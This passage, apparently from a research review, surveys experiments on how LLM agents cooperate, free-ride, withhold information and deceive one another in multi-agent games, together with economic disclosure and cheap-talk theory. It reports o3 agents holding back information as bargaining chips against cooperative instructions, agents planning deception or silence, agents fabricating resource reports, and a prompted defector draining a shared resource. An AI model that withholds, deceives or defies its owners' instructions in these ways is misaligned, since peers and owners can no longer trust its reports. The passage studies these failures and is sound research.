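The free-riding pattern persisted when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's settings and wording for Llama and o1-mini. However, they ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each, because of cost. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning in general from the effect of something else in how OpenAI trained those models. The experiments took place in early 2025, and the models are now old.

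*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) suggests that training matters more than reasoning. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games. Ten of these measured cooperation, including three contribution games like the one above and a commons dilemma. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People contribute an average of about 38% of what they have in such contribution games.

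A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48.4%. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Upgrading an agent could therefore replace a cooperator with a free-rider, or the reverse.

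The two ends of that range are not strictly comparable because the most advanced models, including Opus 4.6, faced only fixed-strategy opponents, and only once per pairing, while the smaller models also played each other. This difference probably doesn't explain GPT-5 Nano's score, since GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even when its opponent had just cooperated.

Model size does not have a consistent effect either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) measured what models contributed in the final round of a contribution game. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the two smaller models gave everything, the 14-billion-parameter model gave half and the 32-billion-parameter model gave nothing. But in the older Qwen2.5 family, the larger model gave more (79%) than the smaller one (48%).

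Some models seem to miss opportunities to free-ride. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen2.5 models play in groups of four for ten rounds. Human players of this game usually begin by giving about half their tokens and give less over time. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, and did not drop in the last round even when the prompt identified it as the last. In Affonso's cooperation games, by contrast, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Steady contributions may therefore come from a model that values cooperation, one that hasn't worked out the incentives, or one that is waiting until the last round to defect.

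### What owners ask for and what they copy

In real use, an agent also has instructions from its owner. Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for several games. Half the prompts described the attitude to take with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and the other half used words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". Each model described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into a program. One game doubles contributions and splits them equally, so with groups of four it is the same as the four-agent example.

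The programs behaved as the prompts asked, and the prompt made much more difference than the choice of model. Across every possible sequence of moves by the other three players, Claude's programs contributed 68% of the time under the prosocial prompts and 8% under the selfish ones, which asked the model to put the owner first. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT, and 39% and 14% for Gemini. Under the selfish prompts, the three models differed by only 6 percentage points.

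Willis and colleagues then simulated what might happen if owners copied one another. Each of 512 users could compare results with another user and tended to adopt that user's model and attitude if the other was doing better. After many generations, groups of four still achieved 65% of the possible gain from cooperation, while groups of 64 achieved 4%. On the scale of the four-agent example, where payoffs run from 10 if nobody contributes to 20 if everyone does, these results correspond to average payoffs of 16.5 and 10.4.

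Large groups do worse partly because a contributor gets back so little of what it puts in. Small groups are also sometimes made up entirely of cooperators by chance, which almost never happens in groups of 64. These all-cooperator groups do so well that other users copy them. In the shared-stock game, groups of four similarly achieved 91% of the possible benefit, while groups of 64 achieved 15%.

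These agents were anonymous, could not communicate and had only two moves, so the simulation leaves out most of what people use to deter each other from cheating. It also assumes that owners care only about payoffs. It is better read as a warning about what imitation could lead to than as a forecast.

### Effort when time is short

Agents can withhold effort as well as resources. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) gave agents their own tasks and measured how often they also did favours for a peer. The favour rate was 86% when agents had 15 turns to finish a task, 43% when they had eight, and zero when they had four. With four turns, the agents still completed 98% of their own tasks.

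The agents could have helped within the four-turn limit. When the researchers kept that limit but told the agents to help the other agent when possible, the favour rate rose to 87%. As in the pool example, helping means giving something up for someone else's benefit. But there's no sign that the agents misled anyone, and their owners might well have approved of their priorities. Still, a network that relies on spontaneous help could lose it when everyone is busy, which may be when it matters most.

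### One defector among four

A group may also need to survive a member determined to exploit it. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) put four agents into GovSim and made one uncooperative. They tried six kinds of bad behaviour, including open greed, deception, threats and panic buying. A separate model wrote five plans for the defector, discarded the unsuitable ones, picked the highest-scoring one and revised it after every round.

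When all four agents were cooperative, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini agents sustained the resource for all 12 rounds and never took more than it could replace. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that an uncooperative agent could cause collapse within one to seven rounds. With a defector, the resource lasted an average of 6 rounds for GPT-5-mini and 5.2 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the average catch per agent fell from 120 to 55 and 48, respectively. One in five GPT-5-mini runs with a defector still lasted the full 12 rounds.

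How fast a group collapsed depended on the type of defector. Greedy agents and those that rushed to take resources first did the most damage. A deceptive agent let the resource last longer, perhaps because it had to appear cooperative. The least damaging of the six types took too much only after a peer had broken the limit, which many people would call enforcement rather than defection.

The experiment measures how fragile a group is, but it cannot show how likely a model is to defect, because the researchers told the defector what to do. They told the greedy agent, for example, to deplete the area as quickly as possible for its own benefit. Under the lake's rules, an agent that only wanted a large total catch would have reason to stop well short of depletion. The groups' resilience is also uncertain, since Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not test ways of stopping the defector.

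An empty lake is poor evidence that any agent cheated, because some groups failed without a defector. Groups of cooperative Llama-3.3-70B agents lasted eight rounds on average, and Mistral-7B groups collapsed in the first round with or without a defector. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups of language-model agents in the original GovSim study also failed to preserve the resource, and it treats such overuse as a coordination failure.

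### The flooded job queue

The same uncertainty applies to the job queue that Anthropic's agents flooded. The run with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs averaged about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

The flooding could be free-riding. If other agents are flooding the queue, an agent that sends one request a minute may never get a job through. If the others are sending few requests, an agent may get ahead of them by flooding the queue. Each agent would then have a reason to flood it whatever the others did, even though all would do better with fewer requests.

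Anthropic instead presents the incident as a failure caused by conformity, in which agents built on the same model respond to the same situation in the same way. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of shared code the same name. A single agent that checks a queue very often is a minor nuisance, but it may not realise that every other agent is doing the same. On this account, the agents failed to foresee their combined effect and were not trying to take more than their share.

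Something similar may already have happened outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues mention that automated programs collecting training data for language models accidentally brought down some small code-hosting sites because so many were downloading at once.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, which should work well if they only need to coordinate. If each agent gains by flooding the queue even when the others hold back, the agreement must also be enforced. Anthropic acknowledges that a forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and motivations. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same time even though they could communicate, and this lowered their overall rewards.

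An experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) could help to distinguish unwillingness from inability. Agents had to request things from each other and respond to requests, and the researchers had a program handle one side of the exchange. OpenAI's o3 achieved 95% of the best possible result when the program answered all requests, but only 15% when the program made the requests and o3 had to answer them. It was clearly capable of doing the task, so the main problem was its failure to help.

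For the job queue, researchers could replace all but one agent with programs that send requests at a modest rate, and tell the remaining agent that flooding the queue would crowd out the others. If the agent slowed down, that would support Anthropic's explanation. If it kept flooding the queue, it would be putting its own jobs ahead of everyone else's, which is selfish but not necessarily opportunistic.

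## Withholding information

An agent that shares information still has it, unlike an agent that contributes computing time to a pool. Sending information often takes almost no resources, so saving them is a weak reason to refuse. In the earlier two-agent data game, sending reduced the sender's payoff by 2. If that reduction fell to zero, each agent would get 5 if the other shared and 0 if the other withheld, regardless of its own choice.

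An agent can still benefit from withholding information if knowing something that others don't is an advantage. A tip about a share price is worth less once other traders know it. A seller of poor data gets a better price if the buyer doesn't know the data are poor.

Information can also give an agent bargaining power. A can refuse to send its data until B sends some in return. A loses nothing by carrying out this threat, so B has reason to take it seriously. But if B makes the same demand, each waits for the other and gets 0 instead of the 5 it could have had.

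### Silence as bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that withholding will sometimes fail even when an agent has something to hide. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) credits Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom with the argument that firms have an overriding incentive to disclose the quality of their products, because rational customers will assume the worst about a firm that stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

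Suppose many agents sell data sets, with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each seller has a signed test report that proves its data's quality. The seller can show or hide the report at no cost, but can't forge one. Buyers know all this and compete with one another, so each data set sells at a price equal to its expected quality.

1. If every seller hid its report, buyers would pay the average quality, 0.5. A seller with data of quality 0.8 could get 0.8 by showing its report, so it would do so, as would every other seller above 0.5.
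2. Buyers would then know that the silent sellers were all below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and would pay them only 0.25. Every seller above 0.25 would now do better by showing its report.
3. The price for silent sellers would fall to 0.125, and more sellers would show their reports. This continues until silence earns nothing.

Every seller whose data has any value ends up disclosing its quality, although no rule requires it. A seller of quality 0.1 would prefer that all sellers stay silent, since it would then be paid 0.5, but it can't stop better sellers from showing their reports. The steps don't have to happen one after another, because a buyer that can work through them will offer a silent seller nothing from the start.

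### Where the argument fails

Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that a silent seller has information it could disclose. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye studied what happens when buyers can't be sure of this. Suppose that only half the sellers have a test report, regardless of quality, and that a seller without one can't prove that it has none. A seller may then be silent because it has no report, not because it is hiding a bad one.

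Let *t* be the quality at which a seller with a report does equally well by showing it or hiding it. Half of all sellers have no report, and their average quality is ½. Another ½*t* of all sellers have a report showing a quality below *t*, and their average quality is ½*t*. Buyers pay silent sellers the average for the two groups together:

price of silence = (½ × ½ + ½*t* × ½*t*) / (½ + ½*t*) = (1 + *t*²) / (2(1 + *t*))

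A seller at the threshold gets *t* by showing its report, so the price a silent seller gets must also equal *t*. This gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Sellers with reports below 0.41 stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from sellers that have no report. About 29% of silent sellers are hiding a report.

The buyers don't lose on average, because they expect some sellers to hide reports and pay less to allow for it. The honest sellers who have no reports lose instead. Their data have an average quality of 0.5 but sell for 0.41, the same price as data from the sellers who hide reports, whose quality averages about 0.21.

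The more common evidence is, the less sellers can hide. If *h* is the share of sellers with a report, the threshold is (√(1 − *h*) − (1 − *h*))/*h*. It falls to 0.24 when 90% have reports and to 0.09 when 99% do. A marketplace could therefore discourage hiding by requiring every agent to keep a tamper-proof log, because a missing log would then look suspicious.

The cost of disclosure can also stop the unravelling. If every seller can get a report but showing it costs 0.1, a seller at the threshold quality *t* gets *t* − 0.1 by disclosing and ½*t* by staying silent. These are equal when *t* = 0.2, so sellers below that quality stay silent.

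Some senders have so much evidence that nobody can tell whether they have shown all of it. One example in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) is a fund manager who trades privately for a trial period before opening a fund to investors. The manager can misstate when the period began and so leave out a bad start. Investors see an accurate trading record but still have reason to doubt that it is complete. A seller's agent could likewise show a month of clean activity logs and leave out the month before.

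Unravelling also depends on buyers being sceptical. A buyer that treated a missing report as neutral would pay 0.5 for a silent seller's data, and sellers with poor data would have no reason to disclose anything. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* raises a similar worry about AI companies, which may find it more profitable to make their products seem trustworthy than to give users evidence they can check.

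Finally, the argument applies only to claims that a buyer can verify. Without proof, a seller with poor data could make the same claims as a seller with good data, as in the earlier sale of stale data.

### Withholding with nothing to gain

In all these cases, agents withhold information because doing so benefits them. Yadav and colleagues tested whether agents would share information when they lost nothing by sending it and had instructions to cooperate.

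Ten agents, all running on the same model, worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent started with its own set of the company's 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and department budgets. Every agent always had two tasks to complete, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. In its turn, an agent could request, send and submit as much as it liked, and it kept a copy of anything it sent. Each completed task earned its agent $10,000 in the game's money, and all the agents were prompted to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

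The best strategy is for an agent to request every missing piece in one round, answer all requests truthfully, and submit the finished tasks in the next round. Ten agents completing two tasks every two rounds would finish 200 tasks. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204. It exceeded 200 because information spreads during the game, so some agents already hold what a new task needs.

In the two partly automated versions, a program either made all the requests or answered them all truthfully, and the agents did the rest. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the 204-task ceiling, and the share of requests that agents answered truthfully in the normal game.

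| Model | Normal game | Requests answered in normal game | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 108% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 88% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 95% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 52% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 45% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 66% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 60% | 15% | 95% |
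| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 77% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro's figure exceeds 100% because its agents also sent useful information that nobody had requested. More capable models did not do consistently better. Across the eight models, the correlation between tasks completed and score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, was 0.16. With so few models, that is indistinguishable from zero.

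Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini cooperated poorly. All three did well when a program answered their requests, so they knew how to ask for information and submit tasks. When a program made the requests and they had to answer, they completed less than a fifth of the possible tasks. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, did well when answering a program's requests and poorly when it had to make its own.

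The researchers searched 8,807 of the agents' private notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting their own tasks first. They found them in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything. The Gemini-2.5-Pro agents tended to answer requests first.

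These notes may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but they fit the bargaining problem described above, in which each agent waits for the other to go first.

### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three separate changes to the normal game. In the first, they told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks at once. In the second, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of a task's value. In the third, they hid the table of each agent's revenue, the system's public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

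| Model | Normal game | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

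The bonus had its largest effect on o3, whose output nearly tripled but still reached only half of the ceiling. For GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the explicit instructions worked better than the bonus and cost nothing. Hiding information helped the weaker performers but may have harmed Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because its agents had used the public information to coordinate.

### Unwilling or overwhelmed?

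A simple refusal to cooperate does not easily explain the results for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when a program made the requests for its agents, although this should only have saved them work. In the normal game, its agents answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained the phrases about withholding or leverage.

The more detailed results suggest that withholding wasn't the only problem. When the program made the requests, o3-mini agents submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the information, down from 95% in the normal game. GPT-5-mini agents' submission rate fell from 95% to 71%, and they completed less than half as many tasks even though they answered a larger share of requests (65%, up from 45%). An agent that doesn't submit its own finished task loses $10,000 and withholds nothing from its peers.

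In every round, the program requested each missing piece from every agent that held it, so some agents may have lost track of their own work. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 handled the same volume of requests well. This version of the game seems to measure both an agent's willingness to help and its ability to handle many requests at once.

The case against o3 is stronger, since its notes often mention bargaining and it left 40% of requests unanswered in the normal game. Refusals compound when a task needs four pieces. If an agent asked one holder for each piece, and each request had an independent 60% chance of success, it would get all four only 13% of the time. But o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks it could have submitted. The sharing bonus raised that rate to 77%, while the share of requests o3 answered rose only from 60% to 69%. Most of the visible improvement was therefore in submitting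 tasks, which the bonus didn't reward. Agents sent about half as many messages per completed task with the bonus, so less haggling may have made it easier to notice when a task was ready to submit.

An agent could also gain something by withholding. Sending a piece did not directly change the sender's revenue, but if other agents would share only in return for something, an agent could hold a piece back to trade for what it needed. All ten agents ran on the same model, so an o3 agent that expected its peers to haggle was often right. The prompt also listed every agent's revenue, which could have encouraged agents to compete for first place. Output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5-mini when the researchers hid the list, but they hid other information at the same time, so the list may not have been the cause.

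Even a successful bargain would have gone against the instruction to maximise the group's revenue. Some agents in the experiment therefore failed to follow a cooperative instruction, and there is reasonable evidence that o3 did so partly by deliberately withholding information. These models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models do the same.

### Plans to say nothing

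An agent that has a reason to compete may withhold information more systematically. In the master's thesis *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) put four GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated world with a shared settlement. The settlement started with 10 units of food and 8 of water, used one of each per round, and collapsed if either ran out. The agents gathered resources in four regions for ten rounds. Each could see events only in its own region, so they depended on one another for news of the others.

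Each round, an agent wrote a private plan that only the experimenter could see. It could then send one public message and one private message, or say nothing. Finally, it chose to move, gather, deposit resources in the settlement or stay where it was. The prompts did not mention honesty or deception. In some groups, all four agents had the goal of keeping the settlement alive. In others, each agent's goal was to end with more resources than anyone else. The mixed groups had two cooperative agents, one competitive agent and one whose goal was to visit every region.

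Shi ran 50 games with each type of group, for a total of 6,000 agent-rounds (one agent's conduct in one round). A program compared each agent's messages with what that agent had seen. A language model then judged whether the agent's private plan had expressed an intention to deceive or withhold that matched what the agent did. Shi calls rounds with such a match premeditated.

| Goals in the group | Messages per agent per round | Deceptive share of checkable messages | Premeditated rounds | Premeditated rounds with no deceptive message |
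|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 0.86 | 28.7% | 4.8% | 61.1% |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 19.3% | 10.2% | 85.2% |
| All competitive | 0.41 | 21.7% | 24.7% | 92.9% |

The competitive agents mostly planned to withhold information. They planned to deceive or withhold about five times as often as the cooperative agents, but sent fewer than half as many messages. In about 23% of their agent-rounds, they had such a plan but sent no deceptive message. They also spent more of their time gathering resources and contributed less to the settlement. Three of their 50 settlements died, while all the settlements in the other groups survived. In one game with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, a competitive agent wrote that it "won't publicly confirm my next move or inventory", and then sent no message.

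The cooperative agents had the highest rate of deceptive messages. However, the program counted a message as a fabrication if the agent described a region it had never visited, even if it was passing on true information from a peer. Some messages were plainly false, as when a GPT-5.4-mini agent reported three units of water in a forest that had none, but the cooperative agents' plans rarely showed any intention to mislead. Shi suggests that these agents may have been filling gaps in their knowledge with plausible claims, and they had more chances to do so because they talked more.

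Much of the silence may also not be deceptive. A competitive agent that keeps its inventory to itself withholds information, but it doesn't necessarily make a peer believe anything false. A round with no deceptive message could also contain a selective one. If an agent reported water in its region but left out a drought it had also seen, the program counted the message as truthful. The silent rounds may therefore include anything from ordinary discretion to serious half-truths.

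The exact rates are uncertain too. The judge was GPT-5.4, the same model as the agents. It seemed much better than a search for suspicious words: Shi's manual checks put the judge's false positives below 5%, while the word search wrongly flagged honest conduct about 94% of the time. But for the same all-competitive groups, the main results of the thesis give a premeditation rate of 24.7% and an appendix gives 42.4%. The thesis mentions revisions to the classification, which may explain the gap. Both sets of figures rank the three types of group in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

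In games that require every agent to announce what it will do, an agent can't plan to stay silent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues conclude in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, based on the settlement experiment, that when agents are free to say nothing, planned deception shifts from false commitments to selective withholding. A test that forces agents to speak could therefore overstate how often they would lie in ordinary use while missing the information they would withhold.

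### Traders who keep their signals private

Withholding information has a clearer financial reward in a market. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), groups of three language-model agents bet on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a certain amount. Each agent received private information, such as whether sales in one country had passed a target, and the three agents' information together determined the answer. The agents took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds. An agent that reveals what it knows too early may help the others move the price before its next turn.

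In half of the market designs, agents could post public comments. These averaged 40 words, while the agents' private explanations averaged 83.5. This difference is weak evidence of withholding, since public comments may just be brief. Galanis therefore had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment truthfully revealed the agent's private information, withheld it or stated the opposite.

The comments became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible end points that the prompt mentioned. Galanis concludes that the agents were reacting to familiar round numbers and not planning ahead. A trader has nothing to lose by revealing information once it has finished trading, so planning would make agents more open on their last turns. But the first and second traders showed little or no extra openness on theirs. The agents were also more open in round 6 of nine-round markets, when the agent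 posting still had another trade to make. The odds of a less truthful comment were about 46% lower then than in round 1.

Telling agents to think about later rounds had no clear effect on their honesty, but telling them what had happened in earlier markets more than doubled the odds of a less truthful comment. This information included the findings that more capable agents earned more and that public comments had no effect on the accuracy of prices. The scale ran from truth through withholding to lying, so the result could reflect more withholding, more lies or both. Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the comments, was also one of the models that traded, and a different judge might have classified some comments differently.

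The withholding may have done little harm. Allowing comments did not measurably change how close the final price came to the truth. Traders could also learn from one another's orders, since an agent that buys heavily reveals something about what it knows.

This worked well only when the reasoning was simple. In April 2026, Galanis ran more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the second-easiest version, all 144 markets ended close to the correct price. In the hardest version, where each agent had two of the three facts and had to work out what the others had inferred, only 17% did. Two thirds of the markets in that version ended near 0.5, so an observer could learn nothing about the answer from the price.

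### Knowing the other side's limit

In a negotiation, an agent's private information can include facts about the other party, as when a supplier knows the most a buyer can pay. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk that an agent will use knowledge of its counterpart's constraints to set its opening offers and take as much of the gain as possible.

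Suppose a product costs the supplier 40, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 80. If the supplier doesn't know the limit and can make only one offer, its best price is 60. It sells half the time, and the average gain is 10 for the supplier and 5 for the buyer. If the supplier knows the limit, it can ask for just under that amount and always make a sale. Its average gain then rises to almost 20, while the buyer's falls to almost nothing.

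When the supplier knows the buyer's limit, no deals fail and the total gain rises from 15 to 20, but the buyer is worse off. The buyer's agent therefore has good reason to keep the limit secret, even though revealing it would produce more trade. If the supplier obtained the limit without the buyer's knowledge, the buyer may also keep bargaining as if it were still private.

Huang and colleagues also studied an agent that reports to others in a cooperative chain and can omit or distort information for its own benefit. They found that warnings and instructions to behave fairly often failed to stop exploitation when the agent benefited from it and nothing in the environment prevented it. By contrast, Yadav and colleagues found that explicit instructions doubled GPT-5-mini's output in a game that offered little reward for withholding.

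More disclosure can lower the total gain from trade. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varied how much agents knew about one another's preferences, values and costs while they traded several resources. When copies of GPT-6 Sol traded with full information instead of a rough summary, their combined gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum. Copies of the weaker GPT-6 Luna improved from 68.9% to 79.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 also did better with full information, but Claude Opus 5.5 did better with less. A marketplace open to all these models may therefore have no single level of disclosure that suits them all.

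## When a false message pays

A lie works only if someone believes it, whereas an agent can withhold information on its own. A peer that knows what an agent wants can take that into account when reading its messages. Economists study how much such messages can convey using models of cheap talk, which are messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff, bind no one and cannot be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these models with ones in which claims can be checked, like the test reports in the previous section, so an agent can stay silent but cannot lie.

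### Asking for a little too much

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. In it, a sender knows a fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose the fact is an agent's workload, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver is a peer that decides how much computing capacity to allot to the agent. The peer wants the allotment to equal the workload, while the agent wants 0.1 more, perhaps to keep some in reserve. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the allotment and the amount it wants. Both know all of this, but only the agent knows its workload.

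Agents would not keep reporting their exact workloads. If the peer believed every report, an agent with a workload of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the allotment it wants. A peer that expected this would subtract 0.1, so the agent would report 0.7, and each further correction would lead to a larger exaggeration.

A vaguer report can be believable. Suppose the agent says only "light" or "heavy", and the peer takes these to mean a workload below or above some cut *c*. The peer's best response is to allot the average workload in each range, which is *c*/2 for "light" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "heavy". An agent whose workload is exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise agents just to one side of the cut would switch. Its ideal allotment, *c* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two allotments on offer:

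*c* + 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = ¼ + *c*/2

This gives *c* = 0.3, with allotments of 0.15 for "light" and 0.65 for "heavy". An agent with a workload of 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does best by saying "light". An agent with a workload of 0.35 would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it does best by saying "heavy".

The agent's bias doesn't get it any extra capacity on average. It receives 0.15 in 30% of cases and 0.65 in the other 70%, for an average of 0.5, which is also its average workload. The bias only makes the allotments less accurate. The peer's average loss is 0.031, compared with zero if it knew the exact workload. The agent's average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if the agent could commit to reporting its exact workload. In this sense, the incentive to deceive is self-defeating, as Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007)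 put it in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*.

### How bias uses up the message

Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium of their model has this form, in which the sender reveals only the interval that contains the truth. (Their original proof contained errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, confirmed that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.)

In the workload example, the indifference condition has to hold at every cut, so with a bias of *b*, each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. A bias of 0.1 makes the difference 0.4, which matches the two intervals of 0.3 and 0.7. Three intervals would not fit, because their total length would be more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and the scale is 1 long.

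The cut between the two intervals is at ½ − 2*b*, so it reaches zero when the bias *b* is 0.25. At that bias, an agent with any work at all prefers to say "heavy", so the peer learns nothing from the word and allots 0.5 whatever it hears. With a larger bias, even an agent with no work would say "heavy".

| Agent's bias | Most intervals possible | Peer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
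| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

These are the best cases. At any level of bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the peer ignores all messages, so the agent has no reason to make them informative. Economists call this babbling. Even two agents with nearly identical interests could get stuck there, although both would do better with more informative messages.

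The limit of 0.25 applies when the agent sends one message and the peer then acts. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, found that a long two-way exchange of messages can improve on this for biases between 0.125 and about 0.35. So a peer facing a rather biased agent may learn something from a conversation that it couldn't learn from a single report.

### Listeners who can be fooled

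According to this theory, an agent can send false messages, but it can't systematically mislead a peer that knows its bias and reasons correctly. Yet senders with obvious motives do mislead people. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, gives the example of Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch who rated internet shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell) and gave none a 4 or 5 between 1999 and 2001. He kept one company at 2 for the short run and 1 for the long run while its shares fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, and he privately disparaged it to colleagues. An investor who knew that Merrill Lynch wanted the company's banking business could have read a 2 as a poor mark, but some investors evidently took such ratings literally.

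Kartik and colleagues added credulous listeners to the model. Suppose the agent now deals with many peers and cares about the average allotment they give it. Its workload has no upper limit. A quarter of the peers believe its report, while the rest know how much it exaggerates. In equilibrium, the agent overstates its workload by 0.4. The credulous peers allot 0.4 too much, and the others subtract 0.4 and allot the right amount. The average allotment is 0.1 above the workload, which is what the agent wanted, so it has no reason to change its report.

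The exaggeration in this example equals the bias divided by the share of credulous peers. If that share fell from a quarter to a tenth, the agent would overstate its workload by 1.0 instead of 0.4. Warning some of the credulous peers would therefore protect them but expose the rest to a bigger lie. If workloads do have an upper limit, heavily loaded agents can't exaggerate by the full amount, and the peers can no longer work out those agents' exact workloads.

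The sceptical peers do rather well here because they learn the exact workload. In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) similarly found that messages are more precise when some listeners are naive than when all are sophisticated, although the messages are also inflated and the resulting actions are biased.

Reports can also be informative when lying has a drawback for the liar, such as a legal penalty or the effort of fabricating evidence. Suppose an agent with a bias of 0.1 incurs a penalty equal to the square of its exaggeration, and that workloads have no upper or lower limit. In equilibrium, the agent overstates by 0.1 and the peer subtracts 0.1. The agent gains nothing from exaggerating and incurs the penalty every time. Stopping would leave it worse off, because the peer would subtract 0.1 from an honest report too.

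An agent's owner also gains from keeping the bias if enough peers are credulous, but if all of them are sophisticated, the owner would gain by removing it or finding a way to prove that it's gone. Kartik and colleagues make this point about banks, which would have little need for a legal rule separating their analysts from their dealmakers if every investor correctly discounted the analysts' advice.

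### Not knowing who is lying

A listener that isn't naive can still be fooled if it doesn't know what kind of agent it is dealing with. In the earlier data sale, fresh data were worth 5 and sending any data cost 2. If only 30% of data sets were fresh, there was no trade, because every seller would call its data fresh.

Now suppose that half the sellers' agents always tell the truth. Out of 100 sellers, 30 have fresh data and say so. Of the 70 with stale data, 35 admit it and 35 lie. When a seller says its data are fresh, the claim has a 30 in 65 chance of being true, which makes the data worth about 2.3 to the buyer on average. At a price of 2.2, a liar gains 0.2 and its buyer loses 2.2. Buyers who are told the data are fresh still come out slightly ahead on average, so they have good reason to buy.

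Liars in this market depend on honest sellers, who make the claim worth paying for. If fewer than about 36% of sellers were honest, buyers would not pay enough to cover the cost of sending the data, and lying would earn nothing. An open network that attracts honest members may therefore also attract more dishonest ones.

Agents may also misjudge how their peers reason. When two sides have opposed interests, the theory predicts that the receiver will ignore every message, because any information that helped the receiver would hurt the sender. Crawford contrasts this prediction with the fake invasion army that the Allies set up in the Thames Estuary in 1944. The Germans overdefended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lights campfires on the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy, Cao Cao, assumes that the fires are a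 trick, takes that road and is caught.

Crawford notes that equilibrium requires players to be rational and to have correct expectations about each other. Agents that have dealt with each other many times may come to have correct expectations. Two strangers' agents meeting for the first time have less basis for them, so the prediction that peers will see through biased reports is least secure in open networks. An agent that distrusts every message can also be exploited, because a sender that expects distrust can mislead it by telling the truth.

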